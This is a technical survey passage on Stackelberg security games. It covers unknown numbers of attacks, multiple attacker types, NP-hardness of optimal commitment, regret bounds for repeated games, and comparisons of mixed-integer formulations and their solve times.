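The choice of strategy is difficult when the defender does not know whether she is observed. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the attacker sees the probabilities she commits to with probability $p$ and otherwise sees nothing. At $p = 1$ its solution is an SSE, and at $p = 0$ it is a Nash equilibrium. A strategy that is both remains an equilibrium strategy for every $p$ in between, so a defender who faces a single attack and whose guards each protect one target need not estimate $p$. With several attacks, her best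 strategy for an intermediate $p$ may be neither. Korzhyk's thesis shows that it may require her to choose at random which probabilities to commit to. For general two-player games with this uncertainty, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr developed an algorithm that alternates between a Nash solver and a Stackelberg solver.

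## Unknown numbers of attacks and several attacker types

The program so far requires a known number of attacks $L$. Often the defender can only forecast this number, for example when poachers set more snares in some seasons than in others. Suppose she knows the probability $q_l$ that the attacker makes $l$ attacks, for $l = 1, \dots, F$, where $F$ is the largest possible number. She commits to one set of coverages without knowing $l$, but the attacker knows $l$ when he picks his targets.

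### One set of attack variables for each number of attacks

Chen and colleagues handle this by giving the attacker a separate response for every $l$. Let $a_{tl}$ be 1 if he strikes target $t$ when he has $l$ attacks, let $z_{tl}$ stand for the product $a_{tl}c_t$, and let $\theta_l$ be the threshold for $l$ attacks. For $K$ guards, the program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{l=1}^{F} q_l \sum_t \big[U_d^u(t)\,a_{tl} + \Delta U_d(t)\,z_{tl}\big]\\
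\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_t a_{tl} = l, \qquad a_{tl} \in \{0,1\},\\
& a_{tl} \ge a_{t,l-1} \ \text{ for } l \ge 2,\\
& z_{tl} \le c_t, \qquad z_{tl} \le a_{tl},\\
& u_t \ge \theta_l - M(1-a_{tl}), \qquad u_t \le \theta_l + M a_{tl},\\
& \sum_t c_t \le K, \qquad 0 \le c_t \le 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The program consists of $F$ copies of the earlier one that share the same coverages, plus the nesting constraint $a_{tl} \ge a_{t,l-1}$. At fixed coverages, each copy finds the attacker's best response with $l$ attacks, breaking ties in the defender's favor, and the objective weights the resulting payoffs by their probabilities. With 100 targets and up to five attacks, the program has 500 binary variables and 605 continuous ones.

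The defender in Chen and colleagues' model has one unit of coverage, so her coverages add up to 1 and none can exceed 1. With $K$ guards, the total rises to $K$ and each coverage needs its own limit of 1. Chen and colleagues say only that the constraint on the total can be changed, but their program already enforces the individual limits, because the lower bound $z_{tl} \ge a_{tl} + c_t - 1$ and the upper bound $z_{tl} \le a_{tl}$ together imply $c_t \le 1$. The version above omits the lower bounds, which positive payoff differences make unnecessary, so it must state the individual limits explicitly.

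### Why the nesting constraint loses nothing

The nesting constraint requires an attacker who gains one more attack to keep all his previous targets and add another. To see that this does not lower the payoff the defender can achieve, fix the coverages and let $v_t = U_d^u(t) + c_t\,\Delta U_d(t)$ be her expected payoff from an attack on $t$. Rank the targets by $u_t$ from highest to lowest, breaking ties by higher $v_t$ and then by target number. Let $S_l$ be the first $l$ targets in this ranking.

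No target outside $S_l$ is worth more to the attacker than a target inside it, so $S_l$ is a best response. Every best response with $l$ attacks contains all the targets worth more than the $l$-th highest $u_t$, so it can differ from $S_l$ only in which targets tied at that value it includes. Of these, $S_l$ includes the ones with the highest $v_t$, so favourable tie-breaking selects $S_l$. Since the ranking does not depend on $l$, $S_l$ contains $S_{l-1}$. The nesting constraint therefore does not change the defender's payoff for any coverages.

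The constraint removes duplicate solutions. If three identical targets have equal coverage and there may be one or two attacks, a solver without the constraint could combine any of the three single targets with any of the three pairs, giving nine combinations with the same value. The constraint requires the single target to belong to the pair, which leaves six combinations.

Nesting also simplifies full enumeration. A nested family of sets corresponds to an ordered list of $F$ different targets, so solving one linear program per list finds the optimum. With 100 targets and up to five attacks, there are about $9 \times 10^9$ lists, compared with $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ ways to choose the five sets separately. For a fixed $F$, the number of lists is at most $n^F$, so the enumeration takes polynomial time.

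Nesting relies on additive payoffs. In the earlier example with two power lines that back each other up, an attacker with one attack strikes the separate installation, but an attacker with two strikes both lines, which the nesting constraint would exclude.

### A game with one or two attacks

The three-target game of Korzhyk and colleagues with one guard shows how much a small chance of a second attack can matter. The attacker makes two attacks with probability $q$ and one with probability $1-q$. The attacker always strikes target 1 first, so only two ordered lists of targets are possible, and each gives a linear program.

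If target 2 comes second, the defender gets $-2 + 2c_1 + q(-10 + c_2)$. Coverage is worth more at target 1, so she always keeps the guard there and gets $-10q$.

If target 3 comes second, she gets $-2 + 2c_1 + q(-1 + c_3)$. The condition $c_2 \ge 0.5 + c_3$ still applies, so the best coverages are again $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and she gets $-1 - q$.

| Probability of two attacks | Payoff from (1, 0, 0) | Payoff from (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
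|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1.05 |
| 1/9 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −10 | −2 |

Moving half the guard to target 2 lowers the defender's payoff by 1 if one attack comes and raises it by 8 if two come. The move is worthwhile when $8q > 1 - q$, or $q > 1/9$, where $q$ is the probability of two attacks. A defender who plans for the most likely number of attacks would ignore the second attack until its probability reached one half, and at $q = 0.25$ she would lose twice as much as necessary. The optimal coverages jump at $q = 1/9$ because less than half a guard at target 2 does not deter any attack.

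With one attack, the threshold can stay between 5 and 6, so the safe big-M constants for striking targets 2 and 3 are negative ($4 - 5 = -1$ and $3 - 5 = -2$). The defender can therefore set $a_{21} = a_{31} = 0$ in advance. This leaves $a_{11} = 1$, and the nesting constraint then forces $a_{12} = 1$. Only the choice between targets 2 and 3 for the second attack remains.

### Attackers who want different things

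Attackers can also differ in what they value. A smuggler and a bomber, for example, rank the same airport's terminals differently. Game theorists call each kind of attacker a type, and a game with uncertainty about the type is a Bayesian game. An unknown number of attacks is a simple case of this uncertainty, in which the types have the same payoffs and differ only in how many targets they can attack.

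Suppose there are $m$ types, and let $q_{il}$ be the probability that the attacker is of type $i$ and makes $l$ attacks. Each type has its own payoffs, and so its own expected payoff $u^i_t$ at each target. The program needs a copy of the attack variables, product variables and thresholds for every combination of type and number of attacks, and the objective weights each copy by $q_{il}$. All copies share the same coverages, because the defender cannot tell the types apart in advance. The nesting constraint applies only within each type, since two types with different rankings may attack entirely different targets.

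The number of binary variables is now $mFn$. Three types, up to five attacks and 100 targets give 1,500.

In Chen and colleagues' program, the defender's payoffs don't depend on the attacker's type. *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games* (Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues, 2016) lets these payoffs vary by type, for types that attack one target each. This changes only the coefficients in the objective.

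### Why types alone make the problem hard

If there is one attacker type with a single attack, the defender solves one linear program for each of the $n$ targets. If there are $m$ types with a single attack each, she solves one for every way of assigning a target to each type, which gives $n^m$ linear programs. With 100 targets, that is a million programs for three types and $10^{20}$ for ten. Casorrán and colleagues note that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time when the number of types is fixed, because the defender can treat all types as one attacker whose actions each specify a target for every type.

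The problem is NP-hard when the number of types can grow. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this in 2006 for general games, in which the payoff table can contain any numbers. Their proof did not cover security games, which have far more structure and might have been easier. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) showed that the problem is NP-hard for security games too, even if every type has only one attack.

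Their proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. An example is "$x$ or $y$" together with "not $x$, or $y$". The security game has a target for each variable and one for its negation, so this example gives targets $x$, not-$x$, $y$ and not-$y$. The defender has one guard per variable, and a permanent guard on a target means that the statement is false. Attacks on these targets give her 0. There is also a bonus target, where an attack gives her 1, and a punishment target, where an attack costs her dearly. All types are equally likely, and they come in three kinds:

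| Type | Number in the example | What he strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 4, one per target | The bonus target if his own target always has a guard, otherwise his own target |
| Pair | 2, one per variable | The punishment target if the variable and its negation both have some coverage, otherwise one of the two |
| Clause | 2, one per clause | The punishment target if every statement in the clause has some coverage, otherwise an unguarded one |

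Simple payoffs produce this behaviour. For instance, a counting type gets 1 from his own target if it is unguarded and 0 otherwise, and always gets 0 from the bonus target. He is indifferent only if his own target is always guarded, and then he breaks the tie in the defender's favour.

With two guards, the defender can earn at most two bonuses, and she earns both only by guarding two targets permanently. The example has eight attacker types, so her payoff is at most 2/8.

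| Targets guarded permanently | Meaning | Bonuses | Punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-$x$ and not-$y$ | $x$ and $y$ are true | 2 | None |
| not-$x$ and $y$ | $x$ is true, $y$ is false | 2 | The clause "not $x$, or $y$" fails |
| $x$ and not-$x$ | Contradiction | 2 | The pair type for $x$ |

The defender reaches 2/8 exactly when the guarded targets correspond to an assignment that satisfies every clause. An algorithm that found her optimal commitment would therefore solve satisfiability.

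Li and colleagues set the loss from punishment to infinity, but a loss of 1 is enough, since any punishment then brings her below the two bonuses. All payoffs in the game can thus be small whole numbers, so the problem with several types is strongly NP-hard and has no pseudopolynomial algorithm unless P = NP. The knapsack reduction for several attacks showed only weak NP-hardness.

Chen and colleagues describe their program as "exact and tractable". It is exact, and its numbers of variables and constraints grow only in proportion to $mFn$. But the time to solve it can grow exponentially, and their bound for enumeration is $\big(n!/(n-F)!\big)^m$ linear programs, which is about $7 \times 10^{29}$ for 100 targets, three types and up to five attacks. "Tractable" is accurate in theory only when the number of types and the number of attacks are both small and fixed. For larger games, tractability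 depends on how well commercial solvers prune the search, and Chen and colleagues support the claim with run times on games of up to nine targets.

### Nash equilibria with several types

The defender's optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy when there is one attacker type and one attack, but generally not when there are several types. To find a Nash equilibrium with several types, Li and colleagues extended the method of adding guards gradually. The types must exchange attack probability among targets without disturbing the defender's incentives, and each step requires solving network-flow problems. The algorithm needed few steps in their experiments, but they could prove only an exponential bound on the number of steps.

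Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is still open. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) poses the question for types with one attack each and notes that the usual order of difficulty is reversed. In ordinary two-player games given by a payoff table, the optimal commitment is easy to compute and a Nash equilibrium is believed to be hard, while in these games the commitment is the hard one. Li and colleagues also stated that equilibrium strategies remain interchangeable when there is more than one attacker type. Conitzer claims this only for generic games, meaning games without coincidences among the payoffs, and cites an argument by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra.

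### When attackers change from round to round

If the game repeats, the defender can estimate the probabilities $q_{il}$ from past attackers, and Chen and colleagues use the program as a subroutine for this. In each of $T$ rounds, up to $C$ attackers arrive with any mix of types and attack numbers. The defender commits to her coverages first and learns the mix only after the round. Her regret is the total payoff of the best fixed coverages in hindsight minus her own total payoff.

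The obvious method is to solve the program each round with the observed frequencies as weights. An adversary can exploit it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, there are two targets, one guard and one attacker per round, who makes one or two attacks. Two sets of coverages matter:

| Coverages | Defender's payoff, one attack | Defender's payoff, two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1/4 | 3/4 |
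| (1/3, 2/3) | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The coverages $(0, 1)$ are better than $(1/3, 2/3)$ when two attacks come in more than 10 of every 13 rounds. The adversary repeats a cycle of 13 rounds, with single attacks in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and double attacks in the others. Each single attack comes just after the frequencies so far have led the defender to switch to $(0, 1)$. She then switches back to $(1/3, 2/3)$, and double attacks follow. Either set of coverages would have earned her 6.75 per cycle if she had never switched. She earns at most 4.5, so her regret grows by at least 2.25 every 13 rounds.

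The remedy is to add noise. In round $r$, the defender averages the past counts of each type and attack number, adds an independent random number between 0 and $1/(\delta\sqrt r)$ to each average, and solves the program with the results as weights. The adversary may know the method and all past rounds, but has to fix the next mix of attackers before seeing her random draw. If payoffs per target lie between −1 and 1 and she chooses the constant $\delta$ well, her expected regret is at most

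$$4CF\sqrt{m(F+1)\,T} .$$

Total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this growth rate, because in some games with two targets every method has a regret of at least $C\sqrt{T}/(4\sqrt3)$. But the constant in the guarantee is large. In the 13-round example the bound is about $13.9\sqrt T$, which falls below the naive method's loss only after about 6,400 rounds. Actual regret may be much lower than the bound.

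The formula does not depend on the number of targets. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) had already obtained such a bound for one attacker per round, using a similar perturbation method. With $m$ attacker types, that method's average regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{m/T}$, whereas an earlier bound grew with the number of targets.

These guarantees apply to the defender's payoff and assume she solves the program exactly in every round. *Learning in Auctions* notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so exponential computation is unavoidable in the worst case.

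Chen and colleagues give a second algorithm for a defender who sees only how many attacks hit each target. Its regret also grows with $\sqrt T$, but it keeps a probability for every strategy on a precomputed list. For 10 targets and one attacker type, their upper bound on the list's length is about 6.4 billion strategies.

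## How solution time grows with the number of targets

Doubling the number of targets $n$ roughly doubles the size of the program, but the solver may need far more than twice the time. The solver works through a series of linear programs. The size of each one grows in proportion to $n$, but the number of them can grow exponentially.

### The size of the program

The table assumes five guards. Its payoff-table columns count the entries per player if the defender lists every assignment.

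| Targets | Ways to place the guards | Payoff table, one attack | Payoff table, three attacks | Variables in the program | Constraints in the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 | 2,520 | 30,240 | 31 | 42 |
| 20 | 15,504 | 310,080 | 17,674,560 | 61 | 82 |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 105,938,000 | $4.2 \times 10^{10}$ | 151 | 202 |

Going from 10 to 50 targets makes the payoff table for three attacks about 1.4 million times larger and the mixed-integer program five times larger. At 50 targets, the table would take up about 330 gigabytes per player.

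### How the branching can explode

The knapsack game from the hardness proof shows how the search can behave. Suppose there are $k$ item targets, where $k$ is odd, $k$ dummy targets, one guard and $k$ attacks. Each item target is worth $2/k$ to the attacker when unguarded, and the defender loses 1 for each one attacked. Preventing an attack on an item target takes a coverage of $2/k$, so the guard can save at most $(k-1)/2$ of them, and the defender loses at least $(k+1)/2$.

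The linear relaxation allows a target to be half saved. It uses all the guard capacity and saves $k/2$ targets, so its bound is better than the true optimum by at least half a point. Fixing a few attack variables at 0 or 1 does not close this gap, because the relaxation can still shift the half target to one of the free variables. The solver therefore cannot discard a branch in which it has fixed at most $(k-1)/2$ variables, and it has to open at least $2^{(k+1)/2}$ branches.

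| Targets, including dummies | Variables in the program | Branches, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 67 | 64 |
| 102 | 307 | 67 million |
| 202 | 607 | $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ |

This bound applies to plain branch and bound. All the item targets here are identical, and commercial solvers detect interchangeable variables and add extra constraints, so they would probably solve this game quickly. Since the problem is NP-hard, no such technique is likely to be fast on every game.

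### The 2009 experiments

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues compared the running times of DOBSS, which works on the full payoff table, and their own program ERASER. Each game had one attack and five guards. They drew random whole-number payoffs for each target, from 0 to 100 for good outcomes and from −100 to 0 for bad ones, and averaged the times over 20 games per size. They ran CPLEX 9.0 on a machine with two 3.2 GHz Xeon processors and 2 GB of memory.

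With 20 targets, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER 0.002 seconds. DOBSS could not go much further, because it ran out of memory before its run times became very long. The three realistic games in the same paper show a smaller but similar difference:

| Game | Defender's assignments | DOBSS | ERASER or ERASER-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles airport, 8 terminals and 6 dog units | 784 | 0.94 s | 0.23 s |
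| One week of air marshal flights, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 s | 0.09 s |
| One week of air marshal flights, large | about 85,000 | Out of memory after 436 s | 1.57 s |

With 25 guards, ERASER solved games with 3,000 targets in 13.3 minutes. If run time grew as a power of the number of targets $n$, the increase from 0.002 seconds at 20 targets would imply an exponent of about 2.6. This estimate is rough because it rests on two points with different numbers of guards, and 0.002 seconds is close to the limit of what a timer can resolve. Still, one would expect this kind of growth with a single attack, where the attacker has only $n$ possible responses.

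ORIGAMI, which finds the attack set without solving an optimisation program, solved the 3,000-target games in seconds. It took 1.51 hours to solve a game with 1,000,000 targets and 10,000 guards in a single run.

Solvers and computers have improved a great deal since 2009, so the solution times are out of date. The memory problem remains, because a payoff table for 50 targets and five guards has 106 million entries on any machine.

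### Targets that nobody will strike

In large games with few guards, most targets do not affect the solution. The defender can identify many of these targets before starting the solver.

With $L$ attacks, the attacker's threshold $\theta$ can fall below a level $k$ only if at most $L-1$ targets are worth $k$ or more to him. Every other target $t$ with an unguarded payoff above $k$ then needs coverage of more than $(U_a^u(t)-k)/\Delta U_a(t)$. If these coverages add up to more than $K$ even without the $L-1$ largest, the threshold cannot fall below $k$. A target whose unguarded payoff is below the lowest level the threshold can reach is never attacked and never needs a guard, so the defender can delete it from the program.

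In the single-attack game with three targets solved earlier, the lowest level is 10. Target 3 can be removed because it is worth only 5 when unguarded.

The saving is much larger in the 2009 games. With 3,000 targets and 25 guards, the defender can reduce the attacker's best payoff from 100 to about 85, and only about 460 targets are worth more than that when unguarded. Letting the attacker make five attacks would hardly change the number of such targets, because the defender could then leave four targets uncovered, which would save her less than one guard. In such games $n$ overstates the difficulty, and a game with 500 targets and 200 guards may well be harder than one with 3,000 targets and 25 guards.

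Raising the lowest possible $\theta$ also permits smaller big-M constants, which tightens the relaxation.

### Which one-attack programs have the tightest relaxations

Casorrán and colleagues compared three programs for games with one or more attacker types, each type making one attack. ERASER has big-M constraints on both the defender's payoff and the attacker's best response. The second program, a version of DOBSS written in terms of coverages, replaces the big-M constraints on the defender's payoff with variables $y_{st}$, which stand for the product $c_s a_t$. The third has no big-M constraints. With a single attacker type, it is the program described earlier that does not need integrality constraints.

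The step that removes the last big-M constant is short. If the attacker strikes $t$, no target $s$ may be worth more to him, which a big-M program writes as

$$u_s - u_t \le (1-a_t)M .$$

Multiplying both sides by $a_t$ leaves $a_t(u_s-u_t) \le 0$, because $a_t$ is 0 or 1 and so $a_t(1-a_t)$ is always zero. Replacing the products $a_t c_s$ and $a_t c_t$ with $y_{st}$ and $y_{tt}$ makes the constraint linear again.

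Casorrán and colleagues proved that in every game the program without big-M constants gives a bound at least as tight as the coverage version of DOBSS, which in turn gives one at least as tight as ERASER. The three-target game, whose true value is −6, shows how far apart they can be, even with the smallest safe constants:

| Program | Bound on the defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| ERASER | 4.74 |
| Coverage version of DOBSS | 3.13 |
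| Program without big-M constants | −6 |

The defender's highest payoff is 5, so ERASER's relaxation excludes almost nothing here. The relaxation puts about 0.62 of the guard on target 1 and the rest on target 3, and divides the attack between them in similar proportions.

The tighter programs are larger. With $m$ attacker types, ERASER's size grows with $mn$, while the other two programs grow with $mn^2$. For 70 targets and 12 types, ERASER has 840 binary variables and fewer than 100 continuous ones. The program without big-M constants has the same binary variables plus 58,800 variables $y_{st}$. Its linear programs each take longer to solve, but the solver needs fewer of them.

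The experiments of Casorrán and colleagues show this trade-off. In the narrow games, they drew all penalties between 0 and 5 and all rewards between 5 and 10. In the wide games, they drew a tenth of the payoffs from a much larger range. The number of guards was 25, 50 or 75 percent of the number of targets.

On games with 10 to 50 targets, two to eight types and narrow payoffs, ERASER was the fastest program in about 80 percent of cases, but the program without big-M constants was fastest on the hardest ones. A second experiment used larger games with narrow payoffs, with 30 to 70 targets and 6 to 12 types, and stopped each run after 30 minutes. The last row of the table reports these runs. The other rows give the average gap between the bound at the start of the search and the true optimum, as a percentage of the optimum.

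| | ERASER | Coverage version of DOBSS | No big-M constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, narrow payoffs | 241% | 39% | 3.1% |
| Gap, wide payoffs | 168% | 19% | 0.35% |
| Large narrow games solved in 30 minutes | 45% | 56% | 95% |

Games are harder to solve when payoffs span a narrow range, probably because many targets are then nearly equally good and the bounds do not distinguish the branches. With a wide payoff range, ERASER was again the fastest on most games, but not on the hardest.

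The choice of program therefore matters a lot when the defender faces many attacker types, but hardly at all when she faces one type in small games. If she compared the programs on easy games, she would pick the wrong one for games with many types.

### When guards have more complicated assignments

All these programs use coverages, which works only if the defender can turn the coverages into a lottery over feasible assignments. In *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations*, a preprint from June 2023, Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues study when this is possible for guards who do more than protect one target each. The linear constraints must be a perfect formulation, meaning that they describe exactly the averages of feasible assignments. For identical guards, the limit on total coverage is a perfect formulation. Perfect formulations also exist for guards who follow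 a path through a network or pair up targets, although some need exponentially many constraints.

The method first solves a MILP in the coverages. If there are too many constraints to write down, the solver starts with a few and adds those that the current solution violates. The method then recovers the lottery by column generation, the technique ASPEN uses to add joint schedules one at a time. One new example is a defender who protects a spanning tree, a minimal set of links that connects every point of a network, against an attacker who cuts one link.

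The two-stage method was faster than branch and price, in which the solver keeps one variable per assignment and runs column generation inside every branch of the search. One reason is that the two-stage method generates assignments only once, after finding the optimal coverages, rather than throughout the search.

Some games have no convenient perfect formulation. Suppose each of two targets costs 2 to protect and the defender has a budget of 3. Protecting the targets with probabilities 1 and 0.5 would cost 3 on average, but any plan within the budget protects at most one target, so the probabilities can add up to at most 1. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, solve budget games of this kind by branch and price.

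They speed up the search with cuts, which are extra constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional ones violate. Their main cut tightens the big-M constraint on the defender's payoff $d$. For identical guards and one attack it reads

$$d \ \le\ U_d(t,c) + \sum_{s\neq t}\big(U_d^c(s) - U_d^u(t)\big)\,a_s \quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $U_d(t,c)$ is again her expected payoff from an attack on $t$. ERASER has the same constraint with $M$ in place of every bracket. If the attacker strikes $t$, all the other $a_s$ are zero and nothing changes. If he strikes $s$, the bracket is just large enough to switch the constraint off, whereas $M$ has to be large enough for the worst $s$. For target 1 in the three-target game, the cut adds $16a_2 + 20a_3$ where ERASER adds $25(a_2+a_3)$.

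Adding this cut for each target lowers ERASER's bound in that game from 4.74 to 3.13, the same as for the coverage version of DOBSS, and requires no new variables. Casorrán and colleagues had already derived the inequality as a step in their ranking proof but did not use it as a cut.

In the budget game, branch and price with the new cuts was twice as fast as the standard version. It also outperformed Benders decomposition, which splits the problem into a main program and smaller ones that send constraints back to it. This speedup is modest compared with the difference between 45 and 95 percent of games solved. The cuts do not change the attacker's big-M constraints, which account for most of the remaining gap in the three-target game.

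### The hardest ratio of guards to targets

Solution time depends on the number of guards as well as the number of targets. *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games* (Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe, AAAI 2012) divides the number of guards by the saturation point, the number beyond which more guards no longer help the defender. Random games took longest to solve when this ratio was about one half. This held for several MILP formulations and several solvers.

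They connected the peak to a phase transition, a sudden change in the typical answer to a yes-or-no question, in this case whether the defender can reach a given payoff. The answer is almost always no when the ratio is low and almost always yes when it is high. It switches near one half, where the hardest games also lie. Satisfiability problems show the same pattern.

Counting the defender's choices gives some intuition. If the guards can deter attacks on only 2 of 20 targets, she has 190 pairs to choose from, and if they can deter attacks on 18, she has 190 choices of which 2 to leave out. If they can deter attacks on 10, she has 184,756 choices.

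Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe also observed that earlier papers had often tested their algorithms away from the hard region. The 2009 experiments are an example. The attacker's rewards and penalties had the same spread, so a typical target needs a coverage of about one half before the attacker's expected payoff from it falls to zero, and about $n/2$ guards saturate a large game. With 3,000 targets that is about 1,500 guards, but the test used 25, less than 2 percent of that number. The test with a million targets also used about 2 percent of the saturating number. The small games with 20 targets and five guards were much closer to the peak.

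A defender who wants to know whether her game is solvable should therefore test it with her actual number of guards, because a run with the same number of targets and very few guards will probably make the game look easier to solve than it is.

### Timings for several attacks

Run times are much harder to find for games with several simultaneous attacks than for games with one. Chen and colleagues report some for the 50 random games on which they checked their program against enumeration. They used five games per size, with two or three attacker types, at most two or three attacks, and one unit of coverage for the defender. They solved both the MILP and the linear programs with Gurobi 9.0.

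| Targets | Types | Most attacks | Linear programs | MILP | One program per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 0.24 s | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 576 | 0.33 s | 0.91 s |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1,728 | 0.33 s | 2.8 s |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 27,000 | 0.39 s | 43 s |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 373,248 | 0.41 s | 596 s |

At nine targets the MILP is about 1,400 times as fast as solving all the linear programs. Its solution time barely rises with $n$, but this is weak evidence about larger games. In the smallest games the MILP takes four times as long as solving all 36 linear programs, so most of its quarter of a second must be the fixed time needed to build the model and start the solver. The measurements cannot show how fast the search time grows until the search takes much longer than this setup. The largest game has 54 binary variables, as many as a game with one type, a known number of attacks and 54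 targets. But in Chen and colleagues' game these variables share only nine coverages and are linked by the nesting constraint, so the solver has far less freedom.

The attacker makes three attacks only in games with four targets, hitting all but one. No game in the table has five attacks or more than one guard.

The enumeration times are more useful for extrapolation, because they are so regular. They come to about 1.6 milliseconds per linear program in games of every size. At that rate, a defender who faces one type and a known number of attacks could estimate how long the same method would take her:

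| Targets | $L = 2$ | $L = 3$ | $L = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 s | 2 s | 25 s |
| 50 | 2 s | 31 s | 56 min |
| 100 | 8 s | 4 min | 33 h |

These estimates are optimistic for 50 and 100 targets, because a larger linear program takes longer to solve, but pessimistic for a computer with many cores, which can solve the programs in parallel. With two or three attacks, enumeration is still workable at any of these sizes, and it avoids big-M constants and their rounding errors. But with three attacker types and up to two attacks each on 100 targets, enumeration would take about 49 years.

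The learning method for repeated games computes one solution per round. Even with nine targets, each solution takes 0.4 seconds, so 10,000 rounds take over an hour.

### What the one-attack timings say about several attacks

The result with 3,000 targets in 13 minutes does not carry over to several attacks. With 3,000 targets, the attacker has 3,000 possible responses if he makes one attack and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ if he makes five. The program is only slightly larger with several attacks, so the 2009 timings still show that a solver can handle its thousands of rows, but they do not show how many branches the solver would need.

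Games with many attacker types are a better guide to games with several attacks, because the number of possible responses multiplies in both. With 70 targets and 12 types there are about $10^{22}$ combinations of responses, and the program without big-M constants solved 95 percent of a set that included games of this size. Five attacks on 100 targets give only 75 million responses. The comparison gives some reason for optimism about moderate $L$, but a weak one, because attacker types choose their targets independently once the coverages are fixed, while one attacker's $L$ choices all depend on the same threshold. The program without big-M constants also has no equally compact counterpart for several attacks.

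The ranking of the programs probably carries over in one respect. The threshold constraints are big-M constraints like ERASER's, so a program that uses them is likely to solve easy games quickly and hard ones slowly. The encoding without $M$ has a tighter relaxation in the examples worked out earlier and needs only $n$ more variables, far fewer than the move from ERASER to $mn^2$ variables adds. It is therefore a good next choice when the program with threshold constraints takes too long.
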